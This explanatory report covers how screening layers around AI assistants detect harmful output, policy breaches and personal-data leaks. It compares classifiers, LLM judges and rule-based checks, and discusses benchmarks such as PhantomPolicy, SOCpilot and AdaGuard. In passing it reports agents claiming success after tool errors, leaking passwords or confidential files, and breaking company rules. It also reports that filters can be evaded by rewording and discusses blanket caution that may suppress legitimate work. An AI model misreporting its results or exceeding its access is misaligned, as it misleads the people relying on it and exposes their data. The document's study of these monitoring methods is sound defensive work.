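| Pattern rules | A banned phrase or a fixed format | Almost none | Misses other wordings and flags harmless text that fits the pattern |
| Small trained classifiers | Labelled examples of each fault | About 20 milliseconds | Does badly on categories, languages or lengths unlike its training data |
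| LLM judges | A rule in words and the evidence to apply it | From about 50 milliseconds to more than 10 seconds | Gives inconsistent verdicts, or confident ones without the necessary evidence |
| Comparison with a source or database | A reliable record | One lookup, or longer if a model does the comparing | Repeats the record's mistakes and misses matches in different words |

Classifiers and judges overlap, because several popular safety models are language models trained to detect a fixed set of harms. Those with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) took 50 to 90 milliseconds per check in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026). Other judges apply policies supplied at runtime instead of a fixed set of harms.

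A judge's delay depends heavily on how much it writes. Kazemi Rad and colleagues report delays of 7.45 and 11.55 seconds in a comparison of judges that can write out their reasoning, and attribute AdaGuard's longer delays to the extra text. *RealGuard* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge that does its intermediate reasoning in internal numerical states instead of text. It took 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for an earlier judge of the same size that wrote out its reasoning, and classified requests slightly more accurately.

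Chaining several model calls multiplies the wait. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed safety checks on simulated robots. Simple string rules added almost no time per task, single calls to a specialised model added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and designs that made several LLM calls added 7.6 to 22.8 seconds. A robot task involves many steps, so the ratios are more useful to a broker than the absolute times.

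How well comparison with a record protects data depends on what the software compares. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, a guard removed any short run of words that matched a protected document. This reduced long verbatim copying to zero, but a questioner with three attempts still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model, because the model could state them in other words. Determined users can sometimes evade filters of any type.

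### GLiNER Guard, one small model for two jobs

Companies often run one model to find harmful content and another to find personal data. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) combines the two jobs in a single encoder, a model that reads a whole text in one pass and scores it without generating text. The operator supplies the text and a list of labels in ordinary words. The model returns the labels that apply to the whole text, such as a category of harm, and marks the exact characters of a name or an address.

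It comes in three versions, released in May 2026. The 147-million-parameter version processes the labels together with each text. The 145-million version processes them separately, so an operator with a long, stable list of labels can store and reuse the results. Omni, with 209 million parameters, starts from a general-purpose model and handles unfamiliar labels better. All three were trained on 467,273 examples, of which 108,702 had personal details marked. The LLM-based safety models in the comparison have 7 to 20 billion parameters.

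On one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, the 147-million-parameter version handled 193.6 requests a second under heavy load and answered 99% of them within 0.9 seconds. When requests came one at a time, it took 0.020 seconds for each, compared with 0.744 seconds for WildGuard, a safety model with 7 billion parameters.

The safety results are weaker than those of the best large models. The two compact versions averaged an F1 of 73.8% and 74.3% across five scores from three benchmarks, and Omni averaged 76.9%. The 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard averaged 86.4% and took 0.051 seconds per request. That speed weakens the usual argument that accurate models are too slow to check everything, though the small model still handled about two and a half times as many requests. Checking answers is a large part of a screening layer's job, and the gap was widest on model answers in a multilingual benchmark,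 where the compact versions scored about 49% and YuFeng-XGuard scored 79.2%.

GLiNER Guard checks for personal data with one model and a set of pattern rules. Minko and colleagues tested the complete system, using the 147-million-parameter version of the model, on 1,810 invented Russian texts containing 13 kinds of data. It averaged an F1 of 84.4% across nine settings, including 79.8% for real estate and 84.9% for banking. The rules handle 11 of the 13 kinds, and the model handles only names (75.7%) and addresses (65.9%). The rules scored 100% on email addresses but 60.4% on phone numbers and 49.6% on passport numbers. The model tends to mark the city, street and flat number separately, and it scored 0.5% on addresses until extra software joined these parts together.

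The model's speed makes it useful as a first filter. In another test, the 147-million-parameter version sent any case in which its confidence was below 95% to the larger YuFeng-XGuard. These cases made up 43% of user prompts and 35% of answers. F1 rose from 66.2% to 77.4% on prompts and from 49.1% to 65.0% on answers. Raising the confidence requirement to 99% sent more than half of the traffic to the larger model, but F1 on answers reached only 70.2%, nine points below YuFeng-XGuard alone. The small model is sometimes wrong with more than 99% confidence, and those cases never reach the larger one.

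GLiNER Guard would probably mark Daniel Webb's name in the broker's reply. Its training labels include bank accounts and card numbers but not incomes, and its safety categories don't cover promises of loan approval. The broker could write new labels, but the two compact versions handle new labels badly. On a test of sorting bank customers' questions by intent, they were right 8% and 1% of the time, compared with 59% for Omni.

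### What to do with a flag

Amazon's AI service Bedrock can block the text and show a set message, mask sensitive details, or only report the finding, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Reporting alone suits a trial period, when the broker wants to know how often a new detector would block or mask text.

Blocking is appropriate when nothing in the text is worth keeping or when software can't remove the faulty part and keep the rest. It is a blunt way to handle questions, because a filter against vaccine misinformation can also turn away a parent who has heard a rumour and wants to know whether it is true.

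If the fault is only a few words, the screening layer can redact them. Redacting Webb's name and income from the broker's reply would leave only the statement that another client got a similar loan. If the point is acceptable but the wording is not, the layer can rewrite the wording, for example by changing "your approval is guaranteed" to "you may qualify". A model that does the rewriting can introduce a new error, so the new version also needs checking.

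Rewording can't fix the Hearthside Loan answer, so the layer should tell the model that the programme isn't on the product list and ask it again. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes this approach for tool calls, where guardrails can pass a call, block it or return corrective feedback. If the agent uses up its retries without fixing the problem, the guardrail blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history. Each retry makes the customer wait for another generation and another round of checks.

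Human review suits cases where a mistake would be hard to reverse, the decision needs judgement, and the customer can wait. It also depends on volume. The broker's detector from the earlier example raised 288 flags a month, or fewer than ten a day, which he could easily read himself. A bank with a thousand times the traffic would get nearly 10,000 a day.

Some cases need more than one response. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, a rule returns a decision and a list of duties. For example, the rule might allow an email but require a notice to the compliance officer and an audit record.

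### When a detector fails or runs out of time

If a detector crashes, loses its connection or takes too long, a system that fails closed stops the request, while one that fails open lets it through unchecked. *Countermind* (2025) proposes a security design that fails closed by default, but acknowledges that failing open keeps the service available.

Microsoft's services differ in how they handle a failed check. If Azure AI Search can't check permissions, it returns an error and no documents. If the content filter for Azure's language models is down or late, Microsoft says the request completes without filtering. The response still carries code 200, which normally signals success. Only an error message inside the response shows that the filter did not run, so software that looks only at the code would miss it. In other products, the operator chooses. WSO2, which makes software for managing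 connections between applications, offers an optional "Passthrough on Error" setting that skips the check when Amazon's guardrail service is unavailable.

Permission checks should fail closed, because a disclosure can't be undone. A check for an unfriendly tone can reasonably fail open if the log records the failure. When every check fails closed, each added check increases the share of replies blocked by outages. If a reply needs five detectors, and each is independently available 99.9% of the time, about 0.5% of replies will be blocked (1 − 0.999^5), or 50 of the broker's 10,000 a month.

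Even a detector that works properly may be unable to decide. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks agents' tool calls against strict formal rules and stops any call whose effect it can't determine. On one benchmark, it would have stopped a call in 76.2% of harmless runs and 72.6% of attacks, most often because the agent lacked the required authority. Stopping one call doesn't necessarily ruin the whole task, but a business would have to record its staff's permissions far more thoroughly before it could use such strict rules. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) was more lenient when it tested an LLM-based guard. It did not count unreadable responses from the guard as confirmed violations, which amounts to failing open.

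### Checking an answer as it appears

Chat assistants usually show a reply while the model is still writing it, so a customer may read a false promise before any detector has checked the whole sentence. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways of handling this. In synchronous mode, the service holds back each piece of text until the check finishes. In asynchronous mode, it shows the text at once and cuts off the rest if it finds a problem. Asynchronous mode can't mask personal data, because the customer may already have seen it.

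Smaller pieces allow quicker rejection but require more calls to the detector, according to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*. The default interval for Bedrock's agents is 50 characters, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). The first 50 characters of "Daniel Webb got a similar loan on an income of $84,000" end at "$84", so a detector given only that piece would read the income as $84.

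*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks a response one sentence-sized piece at a time. It holds each piece in a hidden buffer during the check while the model writes the next one. In the paper's simulation, the average response had 160 tokens (words or parts of words) in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. Checking while the model wrote added only 36 milliseconds at writing speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, because the model took at least 62.5 milliseconds to write each piece, so every check except the last finished before the next piece was written.

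SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences, but it wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point. Repeated checks give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm, and a partial answer can mislead it. "Your approval is guaranteed" looks like a violation until the next sentence explains that a fraudulent lender would say this. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a detector to forecast whether the rest of an answer is likely to be harmful, so it can intervene before an explicit violation appears. That makes sense for dangerous instructions, but with a mortgage rule it would mean stopping a reply over something the assistant had not yet written.

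The broker may not need any of this. At 80 tokens a second, a 160-token reply takes two seconds to generate, so he could hold it back until the detectors have checked all of it.

### When the harm is in an action

An agent can do harm without writing an objectionable sentence. *HINTBench* (2026), a test of agents that go wrong without any attack, includes faults such as skipping a mandatory check before an irreversible step, doing steps in the wrong order, and reporting success after a tool returned an error. If an agent writes "Your application has been submitted" after the lender's website returned an error, a detector can find the statement false only if it also receives the error message. For this reason, *UniGuard* (2026) uses a benchmark that requires a detector to inspect the available tools, the calls and their results.

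An agent's actions can each be permissible but break a rule in combination. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a clinical agent that brings forward several patients' discharges. Each decision is justified, but together they violate the observation period that the hospital's care pathway requires. A detector that checks each action separately would miss the violation.

Checking every step also makes false alarms more likely. The recorded runs in *AgentPolicyForge* averaged about 15 calls. At that length, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of calls would flag about 26% of compliant runs if its errors were independent.

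Some detectors that work on chatbots don't work on agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, its check for ungrounded statements is available for models but not for agents, and adding it to an agent has no effect. An agent's own guardrail also replaces the one on its underlying model, so if the broker gave his assistant new powers and a guardrail that did not cover tool calls, nothing would scan those calls.

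The Agent Control Specification tries to supply the missing context. Its software sends each check a snapshot that can include earlier tool calls, the user's role and the sensitivity of everything the agent has read. In Microsoft's example, an agent with permission to post on Slack can safely post a meeting summary, but the same permission becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. The check keeps no memory between snapshots, so if the developer leaves the confidential document out of the snapshot, the post goes through.

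## Detecting breaches of laws and company policies

A screening layer can enforce a rule only after someone has turned the rule into a test. Some company policies, such as "do not quote a price without its date", are precise enough to use as written, but laws rarely are. To build a test from a legal duty, a firm chooses the rule, writes down when it applies and what it exempts, collects replies that pass and fail, asks experts to label them, and measures how often the experts agree.

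### Turning a rule into a test

Suppose a customer asks a UK investment firm's AI assistant what the firm's Harbour Income Fund pays, and the assistant replies, "8% a year, risk-free." But the fund holds company bonds, so its investors can lose money.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates investment promotions in the UK. Its *COBS 4.2 Fair, clear and not misleading communications* requires firms to ensure that their communications and promotions are "fair, clear and not misleading". People could apply that phrase very differently, but the FCA's guidance is more specific. If a product puts the customer's capital at risk, the promotion should make this clear. If it quotes a yield, it should give a balanced impression of the short-term and long-term prospects. A firm shouldn't call a feature "guaranteed", "protected" or "secure", or use a similar term, unless the term can be a fair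 description and the firm prominently gives the information that makes it fair.

The firm then has to define the scope. The FCA expects firms to take the type of client into account, so a message to a professional investor may need less explanation than one to a member of the public. The rule doesn't cover a third party's prospectus. A sensible first test might cover only replies to retail customers in the UK about the firm's own funds.

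Exceptions to a rule need as much care as the rule itself. A ban on the word "guaranteed" would flag the sentence "no return is guaranteed", as well as accurate descriptions of an annuity with guaranteed income. To allow for the annuity, a detector needs the product record, which shows whether anyone has promised to make the payments.

With the rule and its limits written down, the firm collects examples:

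| Reply | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The fund pays 8% a year, risk-free." | Breach | Investors can lose money, and the reply gives no long-term picture. |
| "The fund paid 8% last year and has averaged 5% over ten years. Payments can fall, and you could get back less than you invested." | Acceptable, if the figures are right | It states the risk and puts a good year in context. |
| "The fund has paid 8% in each of the past five years. As with any investment, its value can change." | Borderline | It hints at risk without mentioning losses, and five good years may suggest a sixth. |

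The firm could settle the borderline case with a stricter policy of its own, flagging any reply that quotes a yield without stating that the customer could get back less than they invested. The third reply would then fail, although a court might have accepted it.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with ROOST, a maker of open-source safety tools, gives practical advice on writing such policies. It recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and four to six short examples close to the boundary. It also recommends avoiding words such as "generally" and "usually", and telling the model to send unclear cases to a person. Early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens was the best length, although the model could handle policies of about 10,000.

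The examples also need reliable labels. Suppose two compliance officers separately label 100 replies. Both flag the same 30 and both accept the same 50. The first officer alone flags another 12, and the second alone flags another 8. They agree on 80% of the replies, but chance accounts for some of that. The first officer flags 42% of replies and the second 38%, so two people flagging at random at those rates would agree on 0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.62, or about 52%. Kappa removes the chance agreement:

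κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A detector that matched the first officer's labels exactly would have 100% recall against them but only 79% (30 of 38) against her colleague's. Before testing any detector, the officers should discuss the 20 replies they disagreed on, add the reasons for their decisions to the policy, and label a new batch.

Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, followed similar steps on a much larger scale. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, covering topics from discounts to false advertising, expanded them to 5,000 with the help of LLMs, and combined them into 40,000 policies. One typical rule allows returns only for orders placed in the last 60 days. GPT-4o labeled the training dialogues by judging one rule at a time, because general-purpose models do best that way, and a dialogue failed if it broke any rule. Human annotators then checked 743 of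 the harder dialogues, and their labels agreed well with the automatic ones (kappa = 0.85).

That is high agreement, but the researchers had first removed ambiguous rules. An investment firm must also comply with ambiguous rules, such as the FCA's requirement that its communications be "fair, clear and not misleading".

### Fixed categories and runtime policies

Many detectors are trained to recognize a fixed list of harms, such as violence, hate speech and self-harm. These lists don't include false promises of a refund, like the one Air Canada's chatbot made. A firm can cover refunds with a policy supplied at runtime, without retraining the detector.

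Hoover and colleagues compared fixed-category detectors with a detector that takes policies at runtime, using 543 test dialogues and policies that covered business rules as well as safety. Two existing detectors, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, had F1 scores of 13.1% and 20.9%. DynaGuard, the researchers' own 8-billion-parameter model for runtime policies, had 73.1%. The researchers gave Llama Guard a custom category called "Policy Violations", so its low score doesn't simply reflect missing instructions. On six standard safety benchmarks, WildGuard averaged 80.0% and DynaGuard 81.1%, so a good score on a safety benchmark is poor evidence that a detector can enforce a business rule such as a returns policy.

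Most of the difference seems to come from the training examples. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on safety data alone had an F1 of 33.3% on the business policies. The same model trained on varied policies reached 75.4%, though it did worse on WildGuard's safety test (68.0%, compared with 79.6%).

DynaGuard can also explain which rule a reply broke, which helps the assistant correct it. In one experiment, the small model Ministral-8B followed 57.3% of its instructions. When DynaGuard explained the faults it found and the model tried again, the figure rose to 63.8%. Feedback from three other detectors produced no improvement.

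OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which companies can download and run themselves, also accepts policies at runtime. In an internal test, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) counted a text as correct only if the model judged it correctly under every supplied policy. The 120b version got 46.3% of texts right, slightly more than the much larger GPT-5-thinking (43.2%). This measure is strict, since 46.3% would correspond to about 93% accuracy on each policy if each text came with ten policies and errors were independent. But the lower number is more relevant to a firm that needs to know exactly which rules a reply broke. According to OpenAI's user guide, each additional policy in a prompt also reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount.

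OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model is slow and expensive to run on everything. The model's written reasoning can include invented content, such as rules that differ from the supplied policy, so a compliance officer can use it as a lead but not as a dependable record of why the model flagged a reply.

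### AdaGuard and the cost of reasoning

Written reasoning slows a judge down, and most messages don't need it. Capital One's AdaGuard, published in October 2026, gives a separate verdict on each policy but tries to reason only about the difficult ones. Kazemi Rad and colleagues built the main version of AdaGuard on Gemma4-E4B, a small model from Google.

The operator runs AdaGuard in one of three modes. With reasoning off, it writes only the verdicts. With reasoning on, it analyses the message, then works out what each policy covers and how it applies before giving a verdict. In automatic mode, it predicts whether each policy will be easy or hard to apply to the message, and reasons only about the hard ones.

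The researchers made the training data from public safety datasets. They used language models to rewrite each harm category as several differently worded policies, then paired messages with some policies that matched their category and some that didn't. Other model calls produced a verdict and an explanation for each pair. The researchers estimated difficulty from how often three models agreed on the verdict.

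In the first stage of training, AdaGuard learned to imitate prepared answers in all three modes. This taught it the format, but in automatic mode it then reasoned about only 0.4% of policies. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Answers scored points for format, correct verdicts and sensible decisions about when to reason. Wrongly skipping reasoning on a hard policy was penalized more than reasoning about an easy one.

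To find out whether reasoning had helped, the training software also asked the model for a verdict on the same policy without reasoning. The reward for correctness depended on both results:

| Verdict with reasoning | Verdict without reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1.5 |
| Right | Right | +1.0 for a hard policy, +0.8 for an easy one |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Wrong | Right | −1.25 |

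A larger model graded the reasoning, and the training software adjusted the rewards based on the grades. Well-written reasoning earned no bonus if the verdict would have been right without it.

The model soon reasoned about nearly every policy without the comparison in the table, but with it, the finished model reasoned about 32% of the policies in the final test. Late in training, reasoning had a modest net benefit, changing about 23% of the verdicts it preceded from wrong to right and about 17% from right to wrong.

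Before writing any policies, the researchers set aside 20 harm categories for the final test, so AdaGuard never trained on policies from them. The test contained 12,291 messages, with an average of 6.6 policies each.

| Detector | F1 on unseen policies | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, reasoning off | 86.6% | 2.6 seconds |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on | 88.2% | 11.6 seconds |
| AdaGuard, automatic | 88.2% | 7.5 seconds |
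| Gemma-4-26b, without special training | 88.8% | 3.9 seconds |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low reasoning | 86.7% | 8.1 seconds |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium reasoning | 86.6% | 22.1 seconds |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high reasoning | 77.7% | 63.0 seconds |
| DynaGuard-8b, reasoning off | 79.6% | 2.3 seconds |
| DynaGuard-8b, reasoning on | 79.4% | 6.7 seconds |

Automatic mode was as accurate as constant reasoning and about four seconds faster. Compared with no reasoning, it raised F1 by 1.6 points but took almost five seconds longer, and that gain is too small to justify the delay when a customer is waiting in a chat window. It makes more sense for checking messages after the conversation.

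Gemma-4-26b, a general-purpose model with no guardrail training, was slightly more accurate than AdaGuard's automatic mode and took about half as long. Kazemi Rad and colleagues argue that the comparison is unequal because AdaGuard is much smaller and needs less memory. Lower memory needs matter to a bank that has to run the detector on its own hardware, but a small firm that rents access to models has less reason to choose AdaGuard.

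More reasoning also does not guarantee better results. gpt-oss-safeguard took nearly eight times as long at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest, and its F1 score was nine points lower. Reasoning did not improve DynaGuard's results on this test. A firm should try several settings on its own examples before choosing the slowest one.

The scores in the table are for whole messages. When each policy was scored separately, AdaGuard's F1 in automatic mode was 80.1% overall, 90.0% on the easy policies and 63.5% on the hard ones. Borderline promotions probably belong with the hard policies.

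None of these results shows how well AdaGuard would handle the Harbour fund. Kazemi Rad and colleagues designed and tested it for user messages. An assistant that claims to have found an investment that pays 8% with no risk has probably broken a rule, even though the customer who asked for one has not. The test policies also came from public safety data, not from statutes or regulators' handbooks.

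The scores of older detectors suggest that AdaGuard's unseen policies were fairly close to ordinary safety categories. WildGuard had an F1 of 20.9% on Hoover and colleagues' business rules but 77.5% on AdaGuard's unseen policies, and Llama Guard 3 had 13.1% on the former and 73.7% on the latter. Differences in how the two papers calculated F1 may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. A policy counted as unseen if it was absent from AdaGuard's training, whether or not it resembled a financial regulation.

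### Violations that depend on hidden facts

Even a detector that interprets policies perfectly will miss a violation if the deciding fact isn't in the text it checks. For example, the same description of the Harbour fund may be adequate for a professional investor but misleading for a pensioner. Extra rules in the FCA's *COBS 4.5 Communicating with retail clients (non-MiFID provisions)* apply when a promotion is likely to reach a retail client, but a detector can't tell from the wording who is likely to receive it.

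In the United States, the number of recipients also matters. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* classes a written message as "correspondence" if it goes to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days. If an assistant sends the same standard paragraph to a 26th investor in that period, the paragraph no longer counts as correspondence.

The problem is worse when an assistant can act. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes an employee who asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". HR had put the sheet there temporarily, and it contains pay guidance that only HR staff and managers may see. The assistant shares all three files. The employee asked in good faith, and nothing in the folder listing suggested a problem.

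The two researchers, both at the software company Atlassian, built a benchmark of such cases called PhantomPolicy. It has 60 risky tasks and 60 safe ones, set in a fictional company with 30 contacts and 40 documents. The risky tasks fall into eight categories, which include emailing a lawyer whose engagement has ended, deleting a thread linked to a live legal matter, and sending a partner a summary that draws on a confidential report. File names and search results never show which documents are restricted.

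Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, attempted every task. Human reviewers found violations in 286 of the 300 risky runs. The models' instructions were to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions, which probably raised the figure.

Wu and Gong then added the company's general rules to the prompt, still without the facts about particular files and people. Violations fell to 122 of 300, but the effect varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the rules in 15 of its 60 risky runs and GPT-5.4 nano in 51. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from better judgement. A model that knows some files are restricted, but not which ones, can reduce violations by becoming cautious about all of them. The study's count of violations on the safe tasks (17 of 300 runs) doesn't show how often the models refused work they should have done.

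A filter that searched outgoing text and visible files for money amounts and words such as "salary" had 96% precision but only 40% recall on the original runs. The filter was deliberately simple, and commercial products use more information, but no analysis of the text alone could show that a contact had left the company.

The researchers' remedy, Sentinel, gives the detector those missing facts. It keeps a map of people, documents and projects, with labels that record who may see what. Before the assistant acts, Sentinel makes a temporary copy of the map, adds the proposed action and checks seven conditions. For example, the assistant might read a public brochure and a confidential financial report, then try to email a combined summary to someone outside the company. Sentinel adds a link from each document to the recipient. The link from the confidential report breaks a condition, so Sentinel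 blocks the email. In doubtful cases, it asks the user to clarify.

Sentinel was right in 93% of the runs. The models committed 304 violations, including 18 on the safe tasks. Sentinel missed 37 of the 304, for a recall of about 88%, and raised five false alarms. In ten of the 37 misses, it asked for clarification, which Wu and Gong counted as a failure to stop the violation.

These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers designed the tests and Sentinel's checks around the same eight categories, and gave Sentinel a complete and accurate map. In a further experiment, removing a random tenth of the map's entries cut recall from 100% to 87%, and removing half cut it to 52%. Removing only the best-connected outside contact cut recall by 23 points. A company with an out-of-date staff directory would do better to correct it than to buy a more sophisticated judge. Sentinel also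 checks only actions, so it would miss confidential information that the assistant typed directly into a reply.

### Checking proposed actions with fixed rules

Sentinel's checks are ordinary code and always give the same result for the same facts. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to plans that people review before anyone carries them out. The study used 200 real incidents from a financial-sector security operations centre, where analysts respond to suspected cyberattacks. Two models proposed responses from a list of five actions, such as isolating a computer from the network or restoring it.

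A rule could make an action mandatory, require another action before it, or require approval for it. The checking software reads the finished plan and repairs it. If a plan contains only "restore the computer", the software first inserts a step to collect evidence, because restoring may destroy that evidence. It then removes the restore step if there is no recorded approval.

The researchers decided against using an LLM judge for this because its verdicts can vary between runs and someone would have to audit the judge as well. Fixed rules produce the same verdict each time and record which rule caused each change.

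Half of the 800 plans came from prompts that included the rules. Including them reduced the share of plans with a violation from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2 but increased it from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In PhantomPolicy, by contrast, rules in the prompt cut the same Claude model's violations from 54 of 60 risky runs to 15. Newer models may behave differently, but a firm can't assume that adding a policy to a prompt will make the assistant follow it. It has to test the exact combination of model, prompt and rules.

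The checking software removed 466 restricted actions that had no recorded approval from the 800 plans, 431 of them restorations. It removed no step that the human analysts had taken in the same incident. The removals prove little, since the software always removes such actions, and some may have had approval that the exported records didn't include. None of the incidents triggered the rules on mandatory steps and ordering, so the main results cover only approvals.

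Fixed rules suit duties that a firm can express as named actions and recorded facts. For the Harbour fund, ordinary software can confirm that the customer is a retail client, that the 8% figure matches the fund's records and that the required risk warning is present. An LLM judge or a person must still decide whether the whole reply gives a balanced impression. Using software for the fixed checks leaves fewer decisions to the less predictable detector, and a failed fixed check is easy to explain to a regulator.

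### Vague, conflicting and changing rules

A high score means that a detector agrees with the firm's experts, who may have misread the law. A court may not settle the matter for years. Under COBS 4.2, a firm that took reasonable steps to comply has a defence against some claims for damages. A well-tested detector might help show that it did, but the rule doesn't specify what level of recall is reasonable. When experts still disagree after discussing a reply, they should label it "unclear", and the detector should pass similar replies to a person.

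Rules also differ by the sender's legal status and by country. Suppose a US firm's assistant writes, "We project a return of 8% a year on the assumptions below, but you could lose money." Investment advisers may publish projections under certain conditions, but brokers have long faced a general ban, according to Mondaq's *Saw This Coming*. A firm that is both needs to know which role the assistant is acting in. As for location, the FCA notes that UK restrictions don't apply to promotions from abroad that can't have an effect in the UK.

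The simplest policy is to apply the strictest rule to everyone. This blocks some lawful replies, and it fails if one country requires a statement that another forbids. The alternative is to record the sender's legal role and the customer's location, then use them to select the right policy before the detector runs. OpenAI advises policy writers to state which rule takes precedence in a conflict. A lawyer has to write this instruction, which the detector can then follow.

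The ban on brokers' projections is an example of a rule that may change. The existing rule, as summarised in an SEC notice, bars communications that "predict or project performance". In early 2026, FINRA proposed an exception. Brokers using it would have to disclose a projection's risks and limitations, including why actual results might differ, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026). If a broker circulated an adviser's marketing material under the exception, the material would count as the broker's own. In June, FINRA (2026) added a requirement to keep written records of the source of each projection. The revised proposal was open for comment until 28 July, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Amends Its Proposal to Allow Projected Performance in Communications* (2026).

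A detector can find most violations of the general ban by looking for projections. With the proposed exception, it would also have to judge the disclosures and check whether the firm had recorded the source, which it can't tell from the reply.

A firm with a runtime policy could rewrite the rule in minutes, but updating the test set would take longer. Experts would have to review every projection they had labelled as a breach, because some would now be acceptable. Until they did, a detector that applied the new rule correctly would appear less accurate than before. The firm would also have to keep the old policy and its dates, because each earlier reply has to be judged by the rule in force when the assistant sent it.

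## Detecting exposure of personal and confidential data

No single detector can enforce a policy like "Never reveal client data", because data can leave a company by at least five routes, and each needs a check in a different place.

### Five routes out

The simplest way for personal data to leak is for an employee to upload it to an AI tool outside the company's own systems. The public register of the NSW Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency, records that a temporary employee uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT between 12 and 15 March 2025. The spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows of information from applicants to a housing programme, including names, addresses and dates of birth. Times News Group's *NSW authority’s AI breach exposes 2000+ locals* (2025) put the number of people affected at 2,031. The agency had not authorised the tool, so a screening layer around an approved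 assistant would never have received the file. A company has to catch this kind of upload on the employee's computer or on its own network. A simple detector can work, because a file with thousands of dates of birth is easy to recognise.

The second route is retrieval that ignores access rules. Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, a workplace assistant, summarised emails in users' Sent and Draft folders that were labelled confidential, although company rules should have blocked its access. The bug became known on 21 January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Access rules are best checked during the search, because a summary may not carry the original email's label, and an output detector would then have only ordinary prose to examine.

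A model can also repeat its training data. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) examines this risk using invented conversations in which users give an assistant personal details to complete a task. Researchers have demonstrated such leaks in experiments, but leaks at companies are harder to document, partly because a memorised phone number looks much like an invented one. A company that trains a model on its customers' conversations should remove personal details first, because after training it can only check the outputs.

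Agents create a fourth route to exposure when they send data to the wrong place. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected the computer's environment variables instead and leaked live passwords. *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 business tasks in a simulation by the security company Cyberhaven. Cyberhaven sells protection against such leaks, and the tasks involved publishing, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents leak data in ordinary office work. A check for sensitive data belongs just before the agent sends or publishes anything, when both the content and the destination are known.

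Logs and other records can also expose sensitive data. If a detector blocks a reply but the system logs the full text, anyone who can read the log can still see the data. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies*, reports that AI agents exposed screenshots containing sensitive company data. Models' written reasoning needs checking too, since it can contain details that the final answer leaves out. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compares several kinds of detector on this reasoning text. Companies can redact records before storing them and delete them after a set period.

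Records can also reach parties the company did not expect. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) cites class actions alleging that trackers embedded in OpenAI's and Perplexity's services passed conversation details to third parties.

### Patterns and checksums

Card numbers are among the easiest data to detect. A pattern rule looks for 16 digits, allowing for spaces or hyphens. Some order and tracking numbers also fit that pattern, so the software can apply the Luhn check, a sum that valid card numbers satisfy. For the test card number 4111 1111 1111 1111, it works as follows:

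1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. The 4 becomes 8, and seven of the 1s become 2s.
2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9. There are none here.
3. Add all the digits: 8 + (7 × 2) + (8 × 1) = 30.
4. The total is a multiple of 10, so the number passes.

Changing the last digit to 2 would give 31, which fails. About one random number in ten passes, so the check removes roughly 90% of accidental matches. Passing shows only that a number is well formed. For example, this number passes, but software developers use it for testing and nobody can buy anything with it.

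Detectors use the Luhn check in different ways. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a privacy tool that ignores any card number that fails the check, which avoids false alarms from serial numbers. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) relies on context instead. Its definition covers 1234-5678-9012-3456 if the text calls it a card number, even though it fails the check, but excludes 4111 1111 1111 1111 if the text calls it an order number. Relying on context is safer for customers who mistype a card number. A single wrong digit always makes the number fail the Luhn check, so a detector that requires a pass would let the other 15 digits through.

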